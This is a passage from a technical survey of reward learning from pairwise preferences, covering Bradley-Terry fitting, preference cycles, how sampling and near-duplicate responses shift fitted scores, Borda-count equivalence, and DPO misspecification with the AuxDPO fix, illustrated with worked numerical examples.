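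The effect is real but small. The best set of scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for noise. A pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time each, would lose 0.082 bits, roughly sixty times the corrected figure. But each model's record averages over many prompts and voters, which can create cycles that no individual has or hide cycles that exist for particular prompts. Chatbot Arena also chose which models to pair. The result is therefore good evidence that one score per model predicts these votes well, but weaker evidence about scores for individual responses.

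Disagreement is much easier to find than cycles. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested an open reward model with 435 million parameters before and after training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Training raised the share of pairs in which the model gave the human's choice the higher score from 57% to 74%. Its scores still contradicted the human choice in 26% of pairs, including 8% in which they had matched it before training.

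These figures compare a reward model with human labels, so they do not measure how often two annotators disagree. The contradictions could come from careless labels, a small network or differences in taste. Even a true 74 to 26 split between people would be compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, which can fit any single pair.

### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model, but evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the HH-RLHF responses. It agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. The human labels in the second group may be mistakes, or the two models may share a preference that the annotators lack, and the models' agreement alone does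 not show which.

Whether a model judge can produce cycles depends partly on how developers use it. In *SEAL*, GPT-4 Turbo marked responses as helpful or harmless, and a fixed rule then gave priority to helpfulness. This procedure sorts responses into ordered groups, so it cannot create a cycle if the marks stay the same from one comparison to the next. A judge that reads two responses side by side could create one, because its choice may depend on accuracy in one pair and style in another. A reward model trained on those choices would have the same trouble fitting them as one trained on the choices of a divided group of people. But the cycles would come from the judge, and they could occur even if every human had a consistent ranking.

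### Does a more detailed encoder make disagreement worse?

In a reward model, an encoder turns each response into a list of features, and a final layer computes the score from those features alone. The model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a model that gives the true probability of every choice. Dong and colleagues prove that this two-step design divides the excess loss into exactly two parts.

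Write p for the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and p̃ for the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the encoder. The excess loss is

average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y'))).

The first term is the information the encoder discards by treating different responses as identical. The second is the remaining disagreement between the averaged preferences and the scores. The split is exact because the scores depend only on the encoder's features, so replacing p with its average over pairs the encoder cannot distinguish does not change the comparison with the scores.

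Suppose all three pairs in the two-thirds cycle among A, B and C are equally common, and the encoder cannot distinguish A from C. People prefer A to B two thirds of the time and C to B one third of the time. The average is 50%, which equal scores fit exactly. If the encoder can distinguish all three responses, the scores must fit the true probabilities, and no set of scores can do that.

| Encoder | Information discarded | Disagreement no score fits | Total excess loss |
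|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell A from C | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Distinguishes all three | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on the total for the general case, assuming that the predicted probabilities are no more lopsided than the averaged ones:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ ℓ² P.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P is a weighted probability that three sampled responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least some margin, and ℓ is the log-odds at that margin. If each larger encoder keeps all the distinctions of the smaller one, e cannot increase as the encoder grows. The proof shows that a lower bound on P rises, but not that P itself always does.

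The researchers tested the idea on synthetic preferences and three human datasets. Jester contains ratings of jokes, which the researchers converted into pairwise preferences, Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot conversations. They used pretrained sentence encoders to supply the features and varied the number of dimensions. As they added dimensions, the discarded information fell and the disagreement term rose in all three datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though this was less clear on MT-Bench. The paper shows these results as curves and does not tabulate the losses.

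Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that a reward model's features can be too rich. The rise in the second term is convincing, but the rise in the total needs another explanation. If an encoder keeps all its old distinctions and adds new ones, the final layer can still reproduce the old scores without using the new detail, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot increase. If the measured total does increase, either the fitting is the cause or the encoders did not keep all their earlier distinctions. In the DPO tests, for instance, the researchers kept the policy fixed while varying the encoder, so the policy's scores were not the best available for each set of features.

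The split still helps us decide what a larger network can fix. If people broadly agree about a detail that the encoder misses, such as a factual error, adding that detail lowers the loss. If they disagree in a way that no ranking can express, adding the detail only moves the loss from the first term to the second. A mixture of people who each follow Bradley-Terry can also make the second term large, so a large second term does not prove that majority preferences form a cycle.

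### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models differently. They argue that a reward model is meant to help choose good responses, so it needs to rank responses correctly but does not need to predict the exact percentage of people who prefer each one. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would work equally well. On this view, many violations of the Bradley-Terry formula are harmless.

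The argument works for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to the same choice as scores of 0, 1 and 5. The argument also works for a policy that can choose any response and has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, because the best such policy always produces the top-scoring response.

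When training includes a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores affects the optimal policy. In the sky example, with λ = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 for B, A and C gave an optimal policy that produced them 28%, 38% and 34% of the time. Raising C's score to 5 keeps the order but changes those figures to 4%, 5% and 91%. Overestimating a gap therefore moves the policy much further from its reference, even though every pair is ranked correctly.

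Gaps between scores also matter when training must trade one outcome against another. Compare a policy that always produces A with one that produces B half the time and C half the time. If B scores 0, A scores 1 and C scores 2, both policies average 1. If C scores 5 instead, the mixed policy averages 2.5 and comes out ahead, but if C scores 1.5, it averages 0.75 and falls behind. The same issue arises across prompts, because one network answers them all and an update that improves one answer may worsen another.

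Sun and colleagues also assume that a true reward exists and that annotators are more likely to identify the better response when the gap in true reward is larger. This rules out majority cycles, as well as the 55%, 90%, 60% example, because A's lead over C should be the easiest to see. Their defence addresses the objection that the probabilities have the wrong shape, but not the objection that there is no single order to recover.

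Even when the assumptions hold, their guarantee requires close agreement with the labels. If a model agrees with at least 1 − δε of the noisy labels, and annotators are accurate enough on all but a share κ of pairs, then the model orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the model must match 99% of the labels, and the theorem guarantees the correct order for at most 50% of pairs. The reward model in *SEAL* matched 74%. Reward models may order responses much better than this bound, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

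The standard training loss can also miss the right order when there is one, as the Elo example from Bertrand and colleagues showed. In a similar case from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The right order is A, B, C, but a Bradley-Terry fit puts B first even with equal numbers of each comparison.

As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the score. This method estimates how often a response wins against the opponents in the data, rather than trying to fit every pair. A mediocre response that mostly faced bad ones can therefore score higher than a good response that mostly faced excellent ones.

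## Why do the fitted scores depend on which responses were compared?

Unlike the classifier that Sun and colleagues propose, the Bradley-Terry fit corrects for the strength of a response's opponents, because a win over a high-scoring response raises a score by more than a win over a low-scoring one. The correction is exact only when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. When they don't, as Munos and colleagues prove, the scores depend on the sampling distribution μ. (Their paper writes π for it.)

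### What the fit gets right

Fix a prompt, and suppose that both responses in each comparison come independently from μ. With unlimited data, the training loss is

L(r) = −Σ μ(y) μ(y') P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the best scores, the derivative of this loss with respect to every score is zero. Take one response, z. Its score appears in the terms where z comes first and in the terms where z comes second. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so for each opponent y the two terms together contribute

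−μ(z) μ(y) [P(z ≻ y)(1 − p̂) − (1 − P(z ≻ y)) p̂], where p̂ = σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The bracket simplifies to P(z ≻ y) − p̂, the difference between the true probability and the predicted one. Adding up over opponents, setting the total to zero and dividing by μ(z) gives

Σ μ(y) P(z ≻ y) = Σ μ(y) σ(r(z) − r(y)), with both sums over y.

The left side is z's average win rate, the probability that z beats an opponent drawn from μ. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict. The fit therefore reproduces every response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. It can overestimate z's chances against some opponents and underestimate them against others, as long as the errors cancel when weighted by how common each opponent is.

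*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* writes the same loss as a constant plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by its frequency μ in the data. The fitted scores give the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, but changing μ changes how closeness is measured.

### Why another sampling distribution gives other scores

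Suppose the best scores for μ predict the wrong probability for some pair, y and y'. Construct a second sampling distribution as follows: half the time draw from μ, and half the time take y'. Every response that μ could produce can still appear. Against this new distribution, y's average win rate is

½ · (its average win rate against μ) + ½ · (its probability of beating y').

This holds for both the true probabilities and those the old scores predict. The first halves are equal because the old scores reproduce y's average win rate against μ. The second halves differ because the old scores predict the wrong probability for the pair. The old scores therefore predict the wrong average win rate against the new distribution. The best scores for the new distribution must predict the right one, so they must differ from the old scores. This is Theorem 2 of Munos and colleagues.

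The theorem also states that the gap between y and y' changes, but the printed proof shows only that some gap involving y changes. The proof can be completed with a new distribution that draws y' with a large enough probability t, above one half, and otherwise draws from μ. The matching equation then forces the predicted probability that y is preferred to y' to within (1 − t)/t of the true probability. At t = 0.95, the prediction can be off by at most about five percentage points. When t is close enough to 1, the old, wrong prediction falls outside this bound, so the gap between y and y' must change.

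A developer could use this to correct almost any single pair by filling the data with one of its two responses, but the errors would then move to other pairs. The theorem does not show that every change in sampling matters or how large the effect would be.

### The scores hold a Borda election

The matching equation also determines the order of the scores. Let f(x) = Σ μ(y) σ(x − r(y)) be the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for a response with score x. This function is the same for every response and increases with x. The true average win rate of a response z equals f(r(z)), so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives this proof for any distribution, provided the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from it.

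Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had already covered the case of equal sampling in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They recognised the average win rate as the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. A developer who fits a reward model to many people's choices is in effect running a Borda election, usually without having chosen that rule over any other. If some responses are more common under μ, the election is weighted so that wins over common responses count for more.

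Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on an artificial population. The options were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility was a. At 0.8 and above, utility was 2a for half the population and zero for the other half, so the average was still a. Average utility therefore rose smoothly throughout. The average win rate, however, fell from about 90% just below 0.8 to 45% at 0.8, because half the population now ranked the option at the bottom. The learned scores closely followed the average win rate and departed from average utility.

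The average includes the chance of drawing the same response twice, which counts as half a win. Leaving such draws out of the data does not change the fitted scores, but it changes the recorded win percentages, because each response is then compared only with the others. When sampling is unequal, these percentages can rank responses incorrectly. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, −0.4 and 2 and make up 80%, 5% and 15% of the draws. The first wins only 24% of its recorded comparisons and the second wins 35%, although the first is better and the fit ranks all three correctly.

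### One cycle and four rankings

In the two-thirds cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When all pairs are compared equally often, the three responses get equal scores because each wins half of its comparisons on average.

Now let C make up 80% of the draws and A and B 10% each. The average win rates are:

- A: 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.667 + 0.8 · 0.333 = 0.383
- B: 0.1 · 0.333 + 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.667 = 0.617
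- C: 0.1 · 0.667 + 0.1 · 0.333 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.500

B gains because it usually beats the response it usually meets. Set C's score to 0. By symmetry B scores s and A scores −s, and B's matching equation is

0.1 · σ(2s) + 0.1 · 0.5 + 0.8 · σ(s) = 0.617,

which gives s = 0.48. The gap between A and B is −0.96, so the model predicts that 28% of people prefer A to B. The true figure is 67%. Making A or B the common response rotates the ranking.

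| Response with 80% of draws | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking | Majority the scores reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal sampling) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie | None, but every prediction is 50% |
| C | −0.48 | +0.48 | 0 | B, C, A | A over B |
| A | 0 | −0.48 | +0.48 | C, A, B | B over C |
| B | +0.48 | 0 | −0.48 | A, B, C | C over A |

The response that appears most often in the comparisons gets the middle score, below the response that beats it and above the one it beats. Four teams could therefore ask the same people the same question, collect unlimited answers and reach four different rankings if they compared the responses in different proportions. With a KL weight of λ = 0.1, training on a score gap of even 0.48 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 120.

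Win-rate matching also explains why the reversed majority is always the one between the two rare responses. Each response's errors against the other two must cancel when weighted by how often each pair occurs. With three responses, the error on a pair times the frequency of that pair is therefore the same size for all three pairs. When C is the most common response, the pair A and B is an eighth as common as either pair that includes C, so its error is larger, at 39 percentage points compared with 5 for each of the other two.

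### A ranking that flips without a cycle

This can happen without cyclic preferences, as in the earlier 55%, 90%, 60% example, where the majorities rank A first, B second and C third.

| | Truth | Equal sampling | A and B 45% each, C 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of A | | 0.550 | 0.533 |
| Average win rate of B | | 0.617 | 0.518 |
| Score of A (C = 0) | | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Score of B (C = 0) | | 1.25 | 1.07 |
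| A over B | 55% | 43% | 52% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% | 76% |

When A, B and C are sampled equally often, B scores highest because it beats C so reliably, even though a majority prefers A to B. When C is rare, B's wins over C have little effect on the scores, and A comes first. If A and B stay equally common, their order changes when C makes up exactly one seventh of the draws.

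In the earlier example, B was a correct explanation, C was the same explanation with an error, and A was a different approach that divided readers. If a language model often makes the error, scores fitted to comparisons of its responses rank B first. Once the developers have trained the error away, scores fitted to new comparisons would rank A first, even though readers' preferences haven't changed. The new scores are less accurate than the old ones at predicting preferences for the two pairs that include C.

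Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a population that produces nearly the same numbers. Option A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Option B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. A majority of 60% prefers A to each of the other options, and 90% prefer B to C. A also has the highest average utility, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B. But when all three options are sampled equally often, the fitted scores rank B first, with an average win rate of 0.60 to A's 0.57. The scores would rank A first only if C made up less than a quarter of the samples.

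### Choosing pairs as well as responses

Developers often choose which responses to compare, so the two responses are not independent draws. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, study this more general case for Elo ratings, where the corresponding choice is who plays whom. They start with the smallest set of comparisons that links all the players, which contains no loops. Exactly one path then connects any two players, and the final gap between their ratings is the sum of the log-odds along that path.

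With three responses there are three such sets. In the 55%, 90%, 60% example, they give the following scores.

| Pairs that annotators compare | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 2.40 | 2.20 | 0 |
| A with C, B with C | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0 |
| A with B, A with C | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0 |

The scores in each row fit that row's data perfectly, but B scores 2.20 above C in the first two rows and 0.20 above C in the last. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the log-odds around some loop of responses do not sum to zero, at least two sets of compared pairs must give different ratings. By continuity, changing how often each pair is compared can then produce infinitely many different ratings. They call the cause intransitivity, but the condition in their proof is that the sum is not zero.

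A developer can move the scores in more ways by choosing pairs than by choosing responses. With ten responses, the developer can freely set 44 pair frequencies but only nine response frequencies. The theorem of Munos and colleagues is therefore the stronger of the two in one respect, because it needs only the freedom to set response frequencies.

The Borda link can also fail when pairs are not drawn independently. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the link for equal numbers of comparisons per pair and warns that it may not hold otherwise. An example from Tang and colleagues shows how badly the ranking can go wrong. Five players are numbered from best (1) to worst (5), and a better player does at least as well against every opponent as a worse one. The only matches are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5, all equally frequent. Player 2 loses to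 player 1 99% of the time and beats player 4 70% of the time. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99% of those games.

The fitted scores for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0. They predict that player 2 beats player 3 about 2% of the time, but the true figure is 60%. The scores also don't follow the recorded win rates, since player 4 wins more of its games than player 2 (40.5% compared with 35.5%) but has a lower fitted score. Fang and colleagues point out that methods which simply count wins ignore indirect comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit does use them, and here the chain of comparisons from player 2 through players 4 and 5 to player 3 causes the wrong prediction.

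Error bars don't reveal this mistake, because they measure how much the scores would vary if the same matches were played again, and the mistake comes from the choice of matches. From 10,000 simulated games, Tang and colleagues computed intervals of 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3.

### When the choice of comparisons stops mattering

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the true scores predict every pair correctly. They therefore satisfy the matching equation for every μ, and the fitted scores don't depend on μ as long as the data determine all of them. If a response never appears under μ, its score doesn't affect the loss and could be anything. When developers choose the pairs, the comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through others. Hamilton and colleagues prove that the final ratings are unique only under that condition.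 For example, if annotators compared A only with B, and C only with D, adding 100 to the scores of both C and D would leave the loss unchanged.

So the fitted scores don't depend on which responses were compared when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the sampling distribution includes every response, the data is unlimited, and the network is flexible enough to represent the true scores.

The order of the scores depends less on the sampling distribution than the gaps between them do. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a better response does at least as well against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high under any μ. With independent draws and unlimited data, changing the sampling distribution can then change the gaps between scores but cannot reverse their order. The five players satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but their ranking failed because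 the pairs were not independent draws. In the 55%, 90%, 60% example, the preferences themselves violate strong stochastic transitivity.

For three responses, we can also calculate how far sampling can move a prediction. The matching equation gives the errors the same sign around the loop, and in log-odds they add up to the loop's sum. Each predicted gap therefore lies between the pair's own log-odds and the value implied by the other two pairs. The prediction for A over B can be anything from 20% to 67% in the two-thirds cycle, and from 14% to 55% in the 55%, 90%, 60% example. When the preferences violate the formula only slightly, the scores depend only slightly on μ. In the earlier population where half the people had clear preferences and half chose at random, the probabilities were 62.5%, 62.5% and 70%. The scores there put A over C between 70% and 73.5% whatever the sampling, and the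 ranking never changes.

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, from tennis matches to about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes, and rejected it on all eight. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that votes between versions of one language model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores implied. But with a very large dataset, a test can detect even a tiny violation. On the Arena votes, giving every pair of language models its own win rate predicted the next vote slightly worse than Elo did, with a loss of 0.6619 compared with 0.6607. So for whole language models, the dependence on sampling is real but probably modest on average. Its size for individual responses to one prompt is much less clear.

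One way to address the problem is to decide in advance which μ the scores should refer to. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the website's methods, defines its scores by default for a uniform distribution over pairs of models. This makes the convention explicit, and it works because the list of models is fixed. Reward models have no such list because the possible responses to a prompt are practically endless, and a uniform distribution over responses depends on whether two wordings of one answer count as one response or two. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-copies can change the scores that standard training produces.

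### Dependence that any learned model has

Scores can also depend on the data for reasons unrelated to the Bradley-Terry assumption. With few comparisons, chance affects every score, especially those of responses that annotators rarely saw. A limited network can also give different responses the same score. Suppose the true scores are 2 for an accurate answer, 1 for a vague answer, and 0 for a fluent but wrong answer. A network that cannot distinguish accurate answers from fluent but wrong ones will rank both above the vague answer if most of them are accurate, and below it if most are wrong. The ranking then depends on μ even though each response has a true score.

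Penalties on large scores have a similar effect. Developers may add one because the best-fitting scores grow without limit when one response wins every comparison. Procaccia and colleagues show that, with such a penalty and equal sampling, a response's actual average win rate equals the predicted one plus a term proportional to its score. The penalty therefore makes high scores too low and low scores too high, but preserves their order. Under unequal sampling, it shrinks the scores of rare responses more because there is less data to counteract it.

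*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives an error bound for the case without misspecification, where a true score exists and the network can represent it. Even then, the bound depends on the number of comparisons and on what the paper calls connectivity, which measures how clearly the compared pairs would reveal a difference between two candidate scoring functions, relative to how much that difference matters on the responses used for testing. In experiments with known scores, the researchers varied the quality of the rejected responses. When nearly all of these were very bad or nearly all were very good, connectivity and the accuracy of the learned ranking were both low.

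More data reduces this kind of error but does not remove misspecification. The same researchers fitted scores to two artificial sets of preferences, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry formula. The sets were designed to have the same best-fitting scores, and the learned scores approached them in both cases as the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the formula, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the set that did not.

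In another test, the researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and evaluated them all on responses from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, while those trained on the other three ranked between 74% and 78% correctly. The datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and criteria as well as their responses, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from forcing preferences into one score. A cleaner test would keep the prompts, people and set of responses fixed, sample the pairs in two different ways, and check whether the two sets of scores converge as the data grow. A preference model, which reads both responses and predicts each pair separately, should converge in such a test, but Munos and colleagues accept that with limited data its predictions would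 also depend on what annotators saw.

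## What happens when some responses or pairs are over-represented?

Halpern and colleagues explain that when a language model answers the same prompt many times, its responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which recurs in paraphrases, reordered explanations, and longer or shorter versions. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to catch. The number of near-copies of an answer depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people prefer.

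Near-copies can change the ranking because the fitted scores rank responses by average win rate. In the earlier population, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. When all three responses are equally common, B ranks first, with an average win rate of 60% to A's 57%. If we add two paraphrases of B and sample all five responses equally often, C falls from a third of the draws to a fifth, so B is compared less often with C, which it easily beats. B's average win rate drops to 56% and A's rises to 58%, so A ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

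### Robustness to approximate clones

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a duplicate candidate cannot change the outcome. Procaccia and colleagues adapt this idea to reward models. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using a text embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

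- The new response and its neighbour get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

The definition applies only when the win percentages in the data match the true ones. With noisy data, an extra copy could add useful information that should change the scores. Procaccia and colleagues also assume that each annotator's reward changes gradually with the distance between responses, so each annotator gives near-copies nearly the same reward.

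Standard fitting violates the second condition because even a perfect copy of a response counts as one more opponent in every other response's average win rate. This effect does not shrink as the copy gets closer to the original.

Their remedy is to weight each response y by w(y), the share of the response space that lies nearer to y than to any other response in the data. The weighted fit minimises

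−Σ w(y) w(y') P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) + (c/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where c sets the strength of a penalty on large scores. The first term is the earlier loss with w in place of the sampling distribution μ.

Suppose the response space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners. The table gives their weights before and after we add a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1).

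| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes most of its neighbour's weight because it lies on the side facing the rest of the square. Together they weigh 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone, and the increase vanishes as the copy moves closer to the original. The other weights barely change, so the loss and the scores barely change either. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust in this sense. It ranks responses by their weighted average win rate and gives the same scores as the standard fit when the responses are evenly spread. In the example with A, B and C, B would stay first if its paraphrases shared its original weight.

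Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance and response space, so the developer still has to decide when two responses count as close. An embedding may place a correct calculation next to the same calculation with one wrong digit, although people value them very differently. Weighting by space also discards information about how common each response is, which some developers want. If the compared responses came from the current policy, users will often see the common ones, and a developer may have good reason to care most about scoring those accurately.

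### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on responses to a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. The researchers built one dataset with added clones and one without. They then trained neural networks on text embeddings, using the standard and the weighted loss, and averaged the scores by topic.

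With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art did after the clones were added. With the weighted loss, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The researchers used a unit cube in the embedding space as the response space and report similar results for other choices. They argue that both datasets were too large for chance to explain the change under the standard loss.

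The study shows that near-copies can change which topic wins, but Procaccia and colleagues stress that it does not measure how common near-copies are in practice. They expect ordinary answers to this prompt to mix the topics more evenly, and the size of the effect depends on who the annotators are. Their theorem also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but each description in the study had only one comparison, as is usual in real preference data. They suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one response, though some groups could then be near-copies of each other. Other weighting schemes might work better than theirs.

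### When some pairs are compared more often

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO) in the ideal case where the policy can give any probability to any response. The best policy then has the same form as with a separate reward model. Given how often annotators compared each pair, its scores predict a total number of wins for each response that matches the actual total. This resembles a Borda election but lacks some of its guarantees. For example, adding an annotator who ranks a response first can make the policy produce that response less often, because that annotator's other choices may raise the runner-up by more.

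Real policies have far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so they cannot express every reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then selects, from the rewards its policy can express, the one that minimises

Σ n(y, y') · KL(P(y ≻ y') ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y'))),

where n(y, y') is the number of comparisons between y and y'. They describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards, with pair counts as weights. The counts matter here even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because the limitation lies in the policy.

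Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. In DPO's terms, this policy can only give the three responses scores of s, −s and 0, in that order, where s = λθ.

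Suppose almost all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets s = 1 and fits these comparisons perfectly. But this gives response 2 the lowest score, −1, even though it is the best of the three. At λ = 1, the policies are as follows.

| Policy | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
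| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1 and 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal pair counts | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, almost all pairs 1 and 2 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| Optimised directly on the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, training has made the best response rarer and the policy worse. Slightly less lopsided data can have the same effect. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves the policy in the wrong direction once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the total. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, nor would a broader reference policy, since the reference already produces each response a third of the time.

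A separate reward model could learn the true scores from any counts that link all three responses. Optimising the one-parameter policy against those scores, with the KL penalty, gives the last row. The two-stage method has this advantage only if its reward model is flexible enough to learn the true scores, since the reward model is a limited network too. The example proves that DPO can fail this way, but because its policy has only one parameter, it is weak evidence about how often DPO fails this way with language models that have billions.

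### Auxiliary scores

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the score of each response in the data. Training fits these numbers together with the policy and discards them at the end. If they were unrestricted, they could explain all the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises them unless they satisfy

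E[δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y)] = 0, with y drawn from π_ref,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This condition limits δ to changes in reward that, to a first approximation, would not affect the policy that reinforcement learning finds.

In the example, the gradients for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −1 and 0, so the condition requires δ to be the same for responses 1 and 2. The true gap of −1 between them must then come entirely from s, so s must be −0.5. Setting δ to 1.5 for responses 1 and 2 and to 0 for response 3 gives scores of 1, 2 and 0, which match all the true gaps. The pair counts no longer matter as long as the comparisons link the three responses. At λ = 1, AuxDPO produces the policy in the fourth row of the table, which has an average reward of 2.20. This is below the 2.42 available because the theory relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only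 when λ is large and the policy stays near its reference.

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks and trained either on part of the benchmark itself or on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset. In all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, AuxDPO improved accuracy at telling better responses from worse ones more than DPO did. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss, beat AuxDPO in one combination.

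The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, also answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. Before training with DPO or AuxDPO, it answered 25.4% correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, but the experiments did not vary the pair counts while keeping everything else fixed. The extra numbers might also help by compensating for mistakes in individual labels, so the results are stronger evidence that AuxDPO works than that uneven counts caused DPO to fall short.

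### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, a reward model should give it the higher score, a condition economists call Pareto optimality. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry fit satisfies this condition when each response can have any score, but may not when one limited function has to score every response.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study this failure in a setting where the voters are principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. An example adapted from their construction has four responses. Helpfulness has two thirds of the votes and harmlessness has one third, and the reward model must score each response by a weighted sum of the two qualities.

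| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| R | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| S | 1.9 | −2.8 | 0.87 |

Q is better than P on both principles, yet it gets a lower score. The fitted weights are about −0.7 for helpfulness and −0.8 for harmlessness, so any improvement in either quality reduces the score. These weights fit the large differences that separate R and S from the other two responses, while the difference between P and Q is so small that comparing them hardly affects the loss.

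Hollender and Kraiczy explain that comparisons influence the fit more when many of them point in the same direction in the embedding space, or when the two responses lie far apart. A larger model may fix the failure on a particular dataset, but for each model size they can construct another dataset on which the model fails. They prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on their parameters.

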